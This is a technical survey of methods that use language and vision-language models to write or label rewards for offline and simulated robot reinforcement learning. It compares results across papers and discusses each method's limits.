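A written instruction can say what matters in a task, for example that the brick has to end up on the other brick by whatever route. A large language model can turn such an instruction into a reward function, written as a short program. Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in a loop, which Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe and rerun:

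1. The language model reads a description of the task and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate in a simulator.
3. The system keeps the candidate whose policy does best at the task.
4. The language model sees statistics for each term of that reward, and writes a new set of candidates.

Eureka automates the trial and error of human reward designers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on 12 simulated tabletop tasks, policies trained with Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards and 17% for sparse rewards.

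The loop depends on the simulator because candidate rewards can't be compared by the returns they produce. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every return by ten without improving the policy. Eureka therefore measures success separately by running each policy, which an offline team usually can't do safely. The loop also requires far more practice than is feasible on a real robot. In Lee and colleagues' set-up for the tabletop tasks, one run of the loop trains 20 policies for 50 million steps each, or a billion steps in all. At ten commands a second, the rate of DeepMind's robot arm, one robot would need more than three years.

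### Choosing reward code without a simulator

Sun and colleagues' PROF keeps the language model and replaces the simulator with a test on recorded data. It uses one expert demonstration. Under a good reward, this demonstration should have a return at least as high as that of any recording in the dataset, and higher than that of copies of itself with random noise added.

PROF makes 10,000 noisy copies of the demonstration by slightly disturbing its states and actions. It leaves the last transition alone, because noise there could turn a success into a failure or the reverse. Each candidate reward then gets a "dominance score":

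score = ½ × (share of recordings with a return of at most λ) + ½ × (share of noisy copies with a return below λ)

The threshold λ is the demonstration's return plus a 1% tolerance, since the dataset may contain other expert attempts. If a candidate places 95% of the recordings and 90% of the noisy copies under the threshold, its score is ½ × (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.925.

The language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) first writes five reward functions. PROF then gives it the functions with the highest and lowest scores, and the model explains why one is better, suggests improvements and writes five new versions. After one or two rounds, PROF labels the dataset with the highest-scoring function overall. Computing the scores takes a few minutes.

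The score can't rule out a useless reward, such as a function that returns 1 at every step. In the half-cheetah data, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the demonstration, the other recordings and the noisy copies would all have a return of 1,000. The threshold would be 1,010, so this function would get a perfect score of 1. In practice, the language model is unlikely to propose it. The score can help to choose among sensible candidates, but the language model has to propose them.

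Sun and colleagues trained IQL on the resulting labels. The table also includes SEABO, a 2024 method that rewards each recorded transition according to its distance from the nearest expert transition.

| D4RL tasks | True rewards | SEABO | PROF, no revision | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 692 | 713 | 686 | 725 | 719 | 700 |
| Ant Maze | 378 | 401 | 398 | 406 | 409 | 404 |
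| Adroit | 116 | 154 | 129 | 124 | 150 | 131 |

PROF's best totals are higher than those for the true rewards in all three groups, including locomotion and Adroit, where the true rewards are dense formulas written by people. Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 102% on Adroit, but that average includes a 400% improvement for a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 points, and the total rose by 29%.

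The last columns show that a third round made the policies worse in every group. The best dominance score can only rise with extra rounds, because PROF keeps all earlier candidates. Sun and colleagues suggest that the language model runs out of useful information and starts to exploit the score. They recommend one round for simple tasks and two for complex ones, but they found this rule by testing the policies in the simulator, and a hospital using PROF would have no such test for deciding when to stop.

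Some of the lead over the true rewards may also come from tuning. More than half of the 32-point difference in locomotion comes from the medium-expert hopper dataset, one of the few for which Sun and colleagues adjusted the reward scale to improve results. They also ran the reward-writing process only once per task, so the results don't show how much the code's quality varies from run to run.

Besides the demonstration, the prompts contained a good deal of information about the true reward. The hopper and walker prompts described a reward based mainly on forward movement, with a small incentive for a healthy posture, and listed the exact limits of that posture. The reward code for these popular benchmarks may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. A team with a new task would have to write the description itself.

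An advantage of writing rewards as code is that people can read them. PROF's reward for the walker gives 5 points per metre per second of forward speed and subtracts penalties for bad posture and jerky movement. It also contains mistakes. One line is meant to reward a change in position but uses the change in speed. Another penalises the walker for holding its torso higher than 1 metre, because the prompt gave 1 metre as the upper limit, while the simulator's code allows 2. At 1.2 metres the penalty is only 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, too small to do much harm, and the policy trained with PROF's reward scored 82 on the medium-replay data, compared with 74 for the policy trained with the true reward.

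The reward for one of the medium-sized Ant Mazes is stranger. It gives 5 points per metre of movement along one fixed axis, plus 3 points times the fraction by which a step reduces the straight-line distance to the goal. For an ant 10 metres from the goal, a 10-centimetre step along the axis adds 0.5 through the first term, while a 10-centimetre step straight towards the goal adds 0.03 through the second. Neither term accounts for walls. The policy trained on this reward still scored 76, compared with 70 for the true reward, though the margins of error overlap. It may have kept to sensible routes because IQL learns only from recorded actions. With a simulator, a designer could run the policy in other mazes to check whether the fixed-axis term does any harm.

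### Revising the code after watching the robot

The newest systems can also use a simulator to check how a robot completes its task. Eureka's language model receives only numbers, so it can't always tell two very different failures apart. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, the instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka produced a humanoid robot that threw the package at the target, which the benchmark counts as a success.

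Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent uses a vision-language model, GPT-5, to evaluate videos of the trained policies. It first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with one term for each. After training, the model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the reward code, and the loop repeats five times.

With the package, an early policy leaned its torso against the box and pushed it to the target that way. The model noticed that the hands had only weak contact and changed the reward for moving the box:

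new reward = old reward × the weaker of the two hands' contact values

If one hand isn't touching the box, the product is zero and the policy gets no reward for pushing. Over the five rounds, the policy's rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the policy was already reaching the target reliably near the start. Eureka's policy was rated 0.28.

The table compares the two systems with the benchmarks' own dense rewards. Both systems were trained with the same language model and the same amount of computing. "Followed" is the rating for following the instruction, from 0 to 1.

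| Reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop followed | Humanoid success | Humanoid followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | 52% | 0.47 |
| Hand-written dense | 74% | 0.68 | 5% | 0.16 |

On the four humanoid tasks, letting GPT-5 watch the videos made the robots follow instructions more closely but succeed less often. For the hand-written rewards on these tasks, Lee and colleagues also give slightly higher figures of 8% and 0.25. The ratings come from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, not from people. GPT-5 chose and revised the rewards by judging the videos itself, so if the two models miss the same faults, the ratings will be too high. The comparison with hand-written rewards is also somewhat unfair, because their designers wrote them to get the task done and had never seen Lee and colleagues' instructions.

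The loop still requires many training runs, because each candidate reward needs its own. On two representative tasks, the success rate rose from 20% with one candidate per round to 100% with eight. The loop also still has an old problem of dense rewards. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from learning to throw it.

Reward code needs numerical inputs, such as whether each hand is in contact or how fast the box is moving. A simulator provides these at every step, and D4RL's datasets record the joint angles and speeds that PROF's reward functions use. Somebody would have had to extract the positions of the blocks from the video before using such code on the recordings from DeepMind's robot arm.

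## Vision-language models as reward labellers for recorded data

Many archives of robot recordings hold little more than video and motor commands, which isn't enough to compute rewards with code. A vision-language model (VLM) can label rewards from the video and a sentence describing the task. Some researchers have VLMs score each recorded action, while others have them compare two recordings, which is how people usually give this kind of feedback.

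### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

The simplest reward of this kind doesn't put a question to the model at all. CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions, converts a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A picture's embedding usually lies close to that of a sentence describing it, so the similarity can serve as a reward:

r(s) = cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the camera image and the task description

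The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. BLIP2, another model of images and text, can supply the same kind of score. RoboCLIP compares the sentence with a sequence of images instead of a single image.

A slightly open drawer looks much like a closed one, so the policy has to learn from tiny differences in similarity. The scores also depend on the wording of the description and on whether the camera images resemble the pictures the model learned from. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such rewards in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, using IQL as the learner on four simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. About half of the recorded episodes were successful. CLIP rewards led to an average success rate of 59.5% and RoboCLIP rewards to 50.0%, while behaviour cloning reached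 51.9% without rewards. On a real robot arm, the policies trained on CLIP rewards failed completely.

### Scoring each action from 0 to 10

In *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and colleagues get more out of the model by having it explain what it sees before it gives a score. Their method, RG-VLM, cuts each trajectory into windows of eight transitions and joins the camera images from each window into one picture. It then queries the VLM twice:

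1. The VLM receives the picture, the names of the actions and the task description. It describes what changed between images and how each action affected progress.
2. The VLM gives each action a score from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the action contributed fully to the goal.

Shorter windows would require more queries, while longer ones would make the joined picture too large, or cost it detail when the system shrinks it. After the scoring, IQL trains on the labelled transitions, with the written instruction as an extra input.

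Lee and colleagues tested RG-VLM in ALFRED, a simulated home where an agent follows instructions such as picking up a butter knife from the countertop. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, supplied the scores for a dataset of 73,000 trajectories. The trained policies attempted 100 household tasks with one to six subtasks each, and their return was the share of the task they completed. Lee and colleagues compared RG-VLM with IQL trained on CLIP, BLIP2 and RoboCLIP rewards, and on a sparse reward of 1 at the end of each recording. The main version of RG-VLM adds this sparse reward to the VLM's scores.

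When the agent started from the same positions as in the recordings, the main version earned 1.12 to 3.15 times the return of the other VLM rewards. Random starting positions lowered every method's return, but the main version's fell the least, by 38.94%, compared with 47.74% for RoboCLIP and 49.91% for the sparse reward alone.

### What the household test leaves open

Every recording in this dataset completes its instruction, though not always by the shortest route. The VLM therefore never had to separate successful attempts from failed ones, which is the main task in labelling an archive like the one DeepMind used for its robot arm. Imitation may also do well on such data, but Lee and colleagues report neither a behaviour-cloning baseline nor a zero-reward control. A single zero-reward run with IQL would have served as both. They also don't report results for a hand-designed dense reward,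 so the test doesn't measure how much of a designer's work the VLM replaces.

The best version also keeps the sparse reward, which raised returns by 14% on average compared with the VLM's scores alone. One possible reason is that the scores are never negative, so a long route can accumulate more reward than a short one. Ignoring discounting, eight actions that score 4 each total 32, while three actions that score 9 each total 27. With discounting, a sparse reward at the end favours the shorter route. Adding this reward requires no extra labelling in ALFRED, since every recording ends in success, but in an archive that includes failures, somebody would first have to find the successful attempts.

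Lee and colleagues also compared three VLMs on 500 random trajectories.

| Model | Accuracy on task completion | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.4% | 26.6 s |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.2% | 17.0 s |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, on one graphics processor | 86.2% | 132.8 s |

The accuracy refers to task completion, so it doesn't show whether the scores for individual actions are right. If the 500 trajectories came from the training data, where every attempt succeeds, a model that always answered "completed" would score 100%.

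The paper doesn't specify whether the times are per trajectory. If they are, labelling 73,000 trajectories one after another with Gemini 1.5 Pro would take 73,000 × 26.6 seconds, or about 22 days. Qwen2-VL on a single processor would take about 112 days. Sending many requests at once would shorten these times, but the VLM would still have to process every window, so the number of queries grows with the dataset.

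### Turning comparisons into rewards

A system can avoid this by having a judge compare a limited number of recordings and training a reward model on the answers. The judge also doesn't have to decide whether a firm grip deserves a 4 or a 6. The usual way to convert such preference labels into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the predicted rewards over two recorded segments, then

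P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the reward model currently predicts R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's choice. It is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Training therefore raises the predicted rewards in the preferred segment relative to the other. The trained reward model can then label a whole dataset, including recordings that no judge has compared.

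Only the difference between R(A) and R(B) affects the probability. If the segments are equally long, adding 1 to every reward leaves that difference unchanged, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies. That depends on how the designer scales the rewards, and it can matter a lot for an offline learner. In a task where a fall ends the episode, adding a larger constant makes staying upright more attractive. In a task that ends with success, the same constant gives the policy a reason to delay.

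### Preference labels from a VLM

Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, applied this idea to fixed datasets. They adapted RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that collects a VLM's preferences while an agent practises. The offline version works as follows:

1. The system draws random pairs of camera images from the dataset.
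2. The VLM describes how well each image achieves the written goal, then uses its own description to choose the better image or declare that it sees no difference.
3. A reward model trains on the choices, leaving out the undecided pairs.
4. The reward model labels the whole dataset, and IQL trains a policy on it.

The simulated tests used datasets from random, partly trained and fully trained policies. One control gave every transition the dataset's average true reward, which serves much the same purpose as a zero-reward run. The table gives percentage success rates for the two tasks where Venkataraman and colleagues measured success.

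| Task and dataset | True reward | VLM preferences | Constant reward | CLIP reward | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, random | 99 | 91 | 19 | 0 | 4 |
| Open drawer, medium | 95 | 85 | 84 | 24 | 88 |
| Open drawer, expert | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Soccer, random | 30 | 23 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| Soccer, medium | 19 | 15 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Soccer, expert | 42 | 42 | 41 | 28 | 41 |

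On the random datasets, the VLM's preferences gave most of the benefit of the true reward. On the other datasets, they did no better than a constant reward, and any differences were well within the margin of error. We would expect this from the experiments with deliberately wrong rewards, since rewards matter most when the recordings are varied and mostly bad.

For the simulated tasks, the researchers reused preference labels that Gemini 1.0 Pro had produced for RL-VLM-F. These tests therefore give better evidence about learning from such labels than about collecting them from a fixed dataset.

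Venkataraman and colleagues tested how many wrong labels the method tolerates by flipping some correct preferences. They conclude that it is robust to 25% wrong labels. This was true for the drawer's random dataset, where success stayed at 99%, but on the medium dataset success was only 52%, compared with 95% for the true reward.

The type of error also matters. VLMs make more mistakes when two images show similar states. When the researchers made label flips more likely for such pairs, success with the random drawer data dropped to zero. It was 51% when they flipped half of all labels at random, even though such labels contain no information. A reward model trained on random labels can evidently do better than a constant reward on this dataset, so beating a constant reward doesn't by itself prove that the labels are good.

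### Dressing an arm

Venkataraman and colleagues then used the method on a real robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm. Like the cloth in DeepMind's experiments, a garment has no obvious positions for a reward formula to measure. The dataset came from an earlier study in which a robot dressed people. It contained 485 trajectories and 26,158 transitions, some of them from failed attempts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared 4,000 pairs of camera images. The reward model and the policy both took point clouds as input, which are sets of 3D points measured by a depth camera.

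The tests used a manikin's arm and a second robot's arm in place of a human arm, and neither appears in the dataset. The robot tried to dress each arm five times in each of three garments. An attempt ended after 60 steps or when the force exceeded 7 newtons, and its score was the share of the arm's length that the sleeve covered. The baseline was DP3, an advanced form of behaviour cloning.

On the manikin, both methods covered about 90% of the arm. On the robot arm, the policy trained on VLM preferences covered 83% and DP3 covered 32%. DP3 kept moving forwards instead of following the direction of the forearm, and the garment often got stuck.

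This is good evidence that the whole system works with real, imperfect recordings and without a hand-written reward. It is weaker evidence for the reward labels, because the two policies also differed in their networks and training methods. Running IQL on the same data with a constant reward would have separated these effects.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

A reward model adds another place for errors to enter. If it overrates a state, the Q-values inherit the mistake and so does the policy. In their 2025 paper on learning without reward modelling, Luu and colleagues remove this step. In their method, PLARE, a VLM compares two segments of a recording, seeing the first, middle and last image of each. The policy then trains on the answers through contrastive preference learning (CPL), an existing method that puts the policy's own probabilities where the Bradley-Terry model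 has rewards:

score(A) = α × sum over the steps of A of γᵗ · log π(aₜ | sₜ)

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score(A)) / (exp(score(A)) + exp(λ × score(B)))

The settings α and λ control the scale of the scores and the weight of the rejected segment. In the simplest case, both equal 1 and each segment has one step. If the policy gives probability 0.6 to the action in A and 0.2 to the action in B, then

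P(A preferred to B) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

When the VLM prefers A to B, training makes A's actions more likely relative to B's. This training computes no reward or Q-value, so it is closer to selective imitation than to offline methods that use Q-values to stitch trajectories together.

Gemini took about 10 hours to compare 10,000 pairs for each Meta-World task. The table gives success rates in per cent. The method in the first VLM row trains a reward model on the same labels that PLARE uses and then runs IQL. The last row is CPL with correct labels.

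| Training | Drawer | Sweep | Plate | Door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 62 | 49 | 39 | 58 | 52 |
| VLM labels, reward model and IQL | 67 | 65 | 49 | 65 | 62 |
| VLM labels, PLARE | 85 | 66 | 59 | 71 | 70 |
| Correct labels, CPL | 87 | 84 | 57 | 85 | 78 |

About 70% of the VLM's labels were correct on three of the tasks and 81% on the plate task. With these labels, PLARE closed about two thirds of the gap between cloning and training on correct labels. Some of its lead over the reward model may come from tuning, because Luu and colleagues chose PLARE's dropout rate (the share of network units that training switches off at random) separately for each task by testing the policies, and they suggest that the reward model needed more tuning than it got. PLARE again had the highest success rates in 10 trials on each of two simple tasks with a real robot arm.

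Skipping the reward model shortens training, from 1.3 hours to 0.4 on the drawer task, but the policy then learns only from segments that the VLM has compared. A reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons can label a million unlabelled transitions, so it suits a large archive better.

### Still images and movement

PLARE's judge sees three images per segment, while RL-VLM-F's sees one. Beck (2025), in *SFO*, argues that a single image isn't enough. A photograph of a pendulum halfway up doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. The policy knows, because its input includes the speed, but a VLM has to infer movement from a sequence of images. Nor can it make much of the recorded actions when these are motor torques. (RG-VLM could include the actions in its queries because ALFRED's have names.)

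Comparing whole trajectories causes a different problem. If one recording starts well and ends badly while another does the reverse, a judge has no good reason to prefer either, even though both contain useful parts.

Beck built a dataset to bring this out. The task is to swing a pendulum up and balance it. Each of 500 recordings lasts 600 steps, half from a competent controller and half from one that drives the pendulum down, in random order. The method, sub-trajectory filtered behaviour cloning (SFBC), cuts the recordings into segments of 100 steps and shows GPT-4o every twentieth image. For each segment, GPT-4o answers two yes-or-no questions. One asks whether a black dot is at the bottom of the stick, which is where it is when the pendulum points up. The other asks whether the stick has moved from one side of the screen to the other. The segment's score is

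P = (1 − probability of "no" to the first question) + (1 − probability of "no" to the second), but at most 1

If the two probabilities of "no" are 0.95 and 0.80, the score is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. SFBC keeps a segment only if its own score and the next segment's are both at least 0.1, on the assumption that a failure seen in one segment probably began in the one before. The policy then imitates the remaining segments, each weighted by P.

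| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SFBC | 73% |
| SFBC without the question about movement | 40% |
| SFBC without the check on the next segment | 13% |
| Filtering whole trajectories | 13% |
| Behaviour cloning | 33% |
| VLM scores as rewards, with the offline method TD3+BC | 27% |
| True rewards, TD3+BC | 27% |
| VLM comparisons of segments | 0% |

The results support Beck's case for segments and for movement, but they come from a single toy task. With 15 training runs per method, 73% corresponds to 11 successes and 33% to 5. The switch between controllers at step 300 also falls exactly on a boundary between 100-step segments, so no segment mixes good and bad behaviour. TD3+BC succeeded only 27% of the time with true rewards, which suggests that it suited this dataset badly, so it isn't a strong baseline.

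The question about movement is also hand-written reward design. Writing it requires knowing that a weak motor has to swing a pendulum from side to side before it can lift the pendulum. Somebody with a less familiar task would have to work out an equivalent question.

### Mistakes that VLM judges make

The dressing experiment produced the clearest list of errors. GPT-4o sometimes failed to detect that the robot was holding the garment and classified the person as already dressed. Labels were unreliable early in an attempt because the cloth had barely moved. In one case, the model's output mentioned a hanger that wasn't there. Venkataraman and colleagues reduced errors on near-identical images by comparing only frames that were a minimum time apart.

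VLMs also tend to label one recording as better when both are equally good or equally bad. RL-VLM-F and PLARE let the VLM label such a pair as a tie, then discard it. In PLARE's experiments, ties made up 3% to 36% of the labels, depending on the task, and leaving them out improved the policies slightly. But a tie between two failures can be informative if the system learns that both are bad.

For this reason, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, returned to scoring, but rated whole segments on a coarser scale. Their method, ERL-VLM, has Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each segment with labels such as "bad", "average" and "good", then trains a reward model on the ratings. In simulation, two levels worked best for sweeping an object into a hole and three for opening a drawer. Four levels made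 the policy worse on both tasks, probably because the ratings became less consistent. RG-VLM has the same VLM rate every action on an eleven-level scale, so there is some reason to doubt that its finer distinctions are meaningful.

The offline test of ERL-VLM compares its learned rewards with sparse rewards and with behaviour cloning, a baseline that RG-VLM's test lacks. When trained on 50 recordings of a real robot arm opening a drawer, behaviour cloning succeeded 23% of the time, IQL with sparse rewards 37%, and IQL with the rewards learned from ratings 60%.

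These error rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. Even better models will lack information that the camera doesn't capture, such as how hard the gripper is squeezing or, in a single image, which way an object is moving.

### Human judges

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to give preference labels to pairs of clips from standard offline datasets. Each worker received a task description, rules for judging and five examples with explanations. The researchers mixed in clips that experts had already labelled and discarded the work of people who did badly on them. In a check on a driving task (turning left at an intersection), the examples and this filter each improved accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time.

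The 98% partly reflects how well people can follow instructions. For the turn, the rules put reaching the finish line and avoiding a collision first, then a faster average speed, with a tie if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. Someone who can write this list has already done much of a reward designer's work, but they don't have to choose numerical weights, which helps. These rules rank a parked car above a crashed one, which most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed did not.

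Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on the answers and ran IQL on the relabelled D4RL datasets. The table gives average scores. A program produced the "scripted" labels by comparing the clips' true rewards. The last two columns use different reward networks.

| D4RL tasks | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels, simple network | Human labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 82 | 74 | 73 | 69 |
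| Ant Maze | 57 | 59 | 56 | 56 |
| Adroit | 59 | 53 | 49 | 54 |

People did about as well as the program, so most of the loss in locomotion came from learning rewards through comparisons rather than from human error. In three simulated driving tasks, the true reward was a hand-written formula with eight factors. Policies trained on it succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 71% for human labels. For the left turn, human labels raised the success rate from 53% to 70%. This is one of the few direct comparisons between human labels and a laborious hand-written reward.

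*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains how a reward model can hurt performance even when the labels are good. Suppose the best route from a state appears whole in one recording, and the pieces of a worse route appear in two others. If the reward model gives one step of the worse route 3 instead of 2, Q-learning may stitch the pieces together and prefer that route. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the dataset contains every step. The paper's method, DTR, first imitates recorded trajectories with high predicted returns, then gradually gives Q-values more influence. With Yuan and colleagues' human labels, DTR averaged 83 on the nine locomotion datasets. IQL averaged 73 with the same labels and about 83 with the true rewards.

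### How many labels, and at what cost

Human labelling costs much less if a few labels can replace thousands. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced VOTP, which uses a few preference labels to label the remaining pairs of clips. A pretrained video model converts each clip into an embedding, and optimal transport, the technique behind OTR, matches unlabelled clips with labelled ones.

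Take two labelled clips, A and B, where a person preferred A, and two unlabelled ones, C and D. Each clip has a weight of ½. Suppose the cheapest matching moves 0.4 between A and C, 0.4 between B and D, and 0.1 between each of the other pairs. The evidence that C is better than D is

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

The largest possible value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6. VOTP adds up this evidence over all labelled pairs and keeps only the labels whose score passes a threshold.

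The researchers tested VOTP on a real robot arm with 50 recordings per task, about half of them successful. For lifting a banana, a person compared 5 pairs and VOTP labelled 2,000 more; for opening a drawer, the numbers were 10 and 3,000. Each policy had 10 attempts.

| Training | Lift banana | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20% | 40% |
| IQL, human labels only | 50% | 50% |
| IQL, human labels spread by VOTP | 80% | 70% |

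Ten attempts is a small sample, but larger simulated tests support the same conclusion. With 10 labelled pairs per task, nearly all labelled by a program that knew the true reward, VOTP averaged 93 on four locomotion datasets, compared with 94 for the true reward and 65 for the 10 labels alone. On four Meta-World tasks, VOTP averaged 68%, compared with 71% for the true reward and 31% for the labels alone. Without VOTP, a reward model needed 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward in locomotion and about 1,000 in Meta-World.

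Luu and colleagues also tested methods that skip the reward model. They conclude that these methods perform poorly with so few labels, but their results are mixed. In locomotion, CPL, the training method behind PLARE, scored 27, compared with 65 for a plain reward model. In Meta-World, CPL did better, with 42% against 31%.

The table compares rough labelling times for one dataset or task. The two human figures assume that a person takes 15 seconds to watch two short clips and choose between them.

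| Method | Amount of labelling | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RG-VLM, scoring every action | 73,000 trajectories | 22 days, if 26.6 s covers a whole trajectory |
| PLARE, VLM comparisons | 10,000 pairs | 10 hours |
| Human comparisons, as in Uni-RLHF | 2,000 pairs | about 8 hours |
| Human comparisons spread by VOTP | 10 pairs | under 3 minutes |

For a single task, a VLM saves perhaps a day of human work, and its labels are probably less accurate. Workers need instructions and examples, and a VLM also needs a carefully worded task description and someone to check its answers. The saving becomes substantial with many tasks. Labelling 2,000 comparisons for each of a hundred tasks would take people more than 800 hours, while a VLM could do it unattended.

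The two can also be used together. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use similarity scores, which take little compute, for most labels and an accurate judge for selected cases. The judge's answers also improve the similarity model. On robot-arm tasks, this matched or beat earlier preference-based methods with up to 80% fewer queries to the judge. The reduction reached 90% when they reused the improved model on other tasks.

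## Reward models trained for robots in general

A reward model trained on comparisons of drawer-opening videos can't score towel folding, so each new task needs new labels and more training. Prompting a general VLM avoids this, but the VLMs of 2023 and 2024 made many mistakes on robot videos. Researchers have since begun to train VLMs on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. They want a single reward model that can score a video of an unfamiliar robot, given only a sentence describing the task.

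GVL (2024) shows a general vision-language model (VLM) the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks it to estimate how complete the task is in each. The shuffling stops the VLM from giving later frames higher numbers just because they come later. A common test is value-order correlation, which compares the estimates with the order in which the camera recorded the frames. It is 1 if the estimates rise throughout the video and about 0 if they are unrelated to time. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ran GVL on 33 collections of robot recordings. It scored 0.57 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.22 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

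ReWiND (2025) trains a small network to estimate a robot's progress on a task. It creates artificial failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its own work. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, retrained ReWiND on about a million recordings and had it rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. The agreement between its ranking and the true one was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is no better than chance. They conclude that a general reward model has to start from a large pretrained vision-language model.

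### From progress estimates to rewards

Suppose a model estimates that a task is 0.2 complete before a robot lifts a cup, 0.5 complete after the lift, and 0.4 complete after the cup slips a little. The usual reward for a step is the change in the estimate, so the reward is +0.3 for the lift and −0.1 for the slip. This is potential-based shaping with progress as the potential and no discounting. The rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first, whatever the estimates in between.

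| Estimates | Step rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | +0.3, −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | +0.7, −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | +0.3, +0.5 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the model rates the middle frame far too high. The total stays the same, but the step into that frame gets more than twice the reward it should, and the step out of it gets five times the penalty. In the third row, the model scores the slipping cup as a finished task. No later frame corrects the error, so a failure gets four times its proper return. The 0.9 in the second row would cause a similar error if the system ended the attempt as soon as an estimate was high enough, because no later frame would correct it.

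Other systems use the estimate itself as the reward at every step, so errors in it don't cancel. If the model estimates 0.9 when the true value is 0.5, that adds 0.4 to the total reward. If the system saves time by querying the model every ten steps and reusing the answer, the same error adds 4. A robot that stops in a position where the estimate is too high keeps collecting the excess reward, much as Popov and colleagues' robot scored well by holding its brick.

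### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) takes a whole video and a task description and gives the final result one score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means every requirement is met.

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict success, progress as a continuous value, or progress in five levels, then used each type of prediction as the reward for a policy trained online. With either type of progress reward, the policy learned almost as fast as with the simulator's true success signal. With predicted success it learned much more slowly, even though the true signal was also binary. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous value, and people can apply them more consistently.

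Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Nearly all of them show success, so a model trained on them alone could do well by answering 5 every time. Lee and colleagues made failures from these videos in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, a language model might propose putting the pepper on the shelf, which the robot partly did, or cleaning the pot, which it didn't do at all.
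- They kept the instruction and cut the video off early, midway or late.

A VLM then checked each new example against the scoring rules and threw out those that didn't fit. Lee and colleagues added recordings from RoboArena, where people watch trained policies attempt tasks on one type of robot and score the results. The team fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on the full set of 45,072 scored examples.

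Shortening videos and changing their instructions is an easy way to get examples of failure, and it forces the model to use the instruction. But the robot in these videos is still competent. It has either not finished the task yet or done a different task well. Examples of mistakes such as dropped cups and missed grasps come almost entirely from RoboArena.

### What RoboRewardBench measures

RoboRewardBench, the test set, has 2,831 examples from 14 kinds of robot, with task descriptions that don't appear in the training set. A person checked every label. A model's error is the average distance between its predicted score and the correct one. For scale, if all five scores were equally common, a model that always predicted 3 would have an error of 1.2.

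The table gives some of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested.

| Rank | Model | Error, all datasets | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
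| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 |

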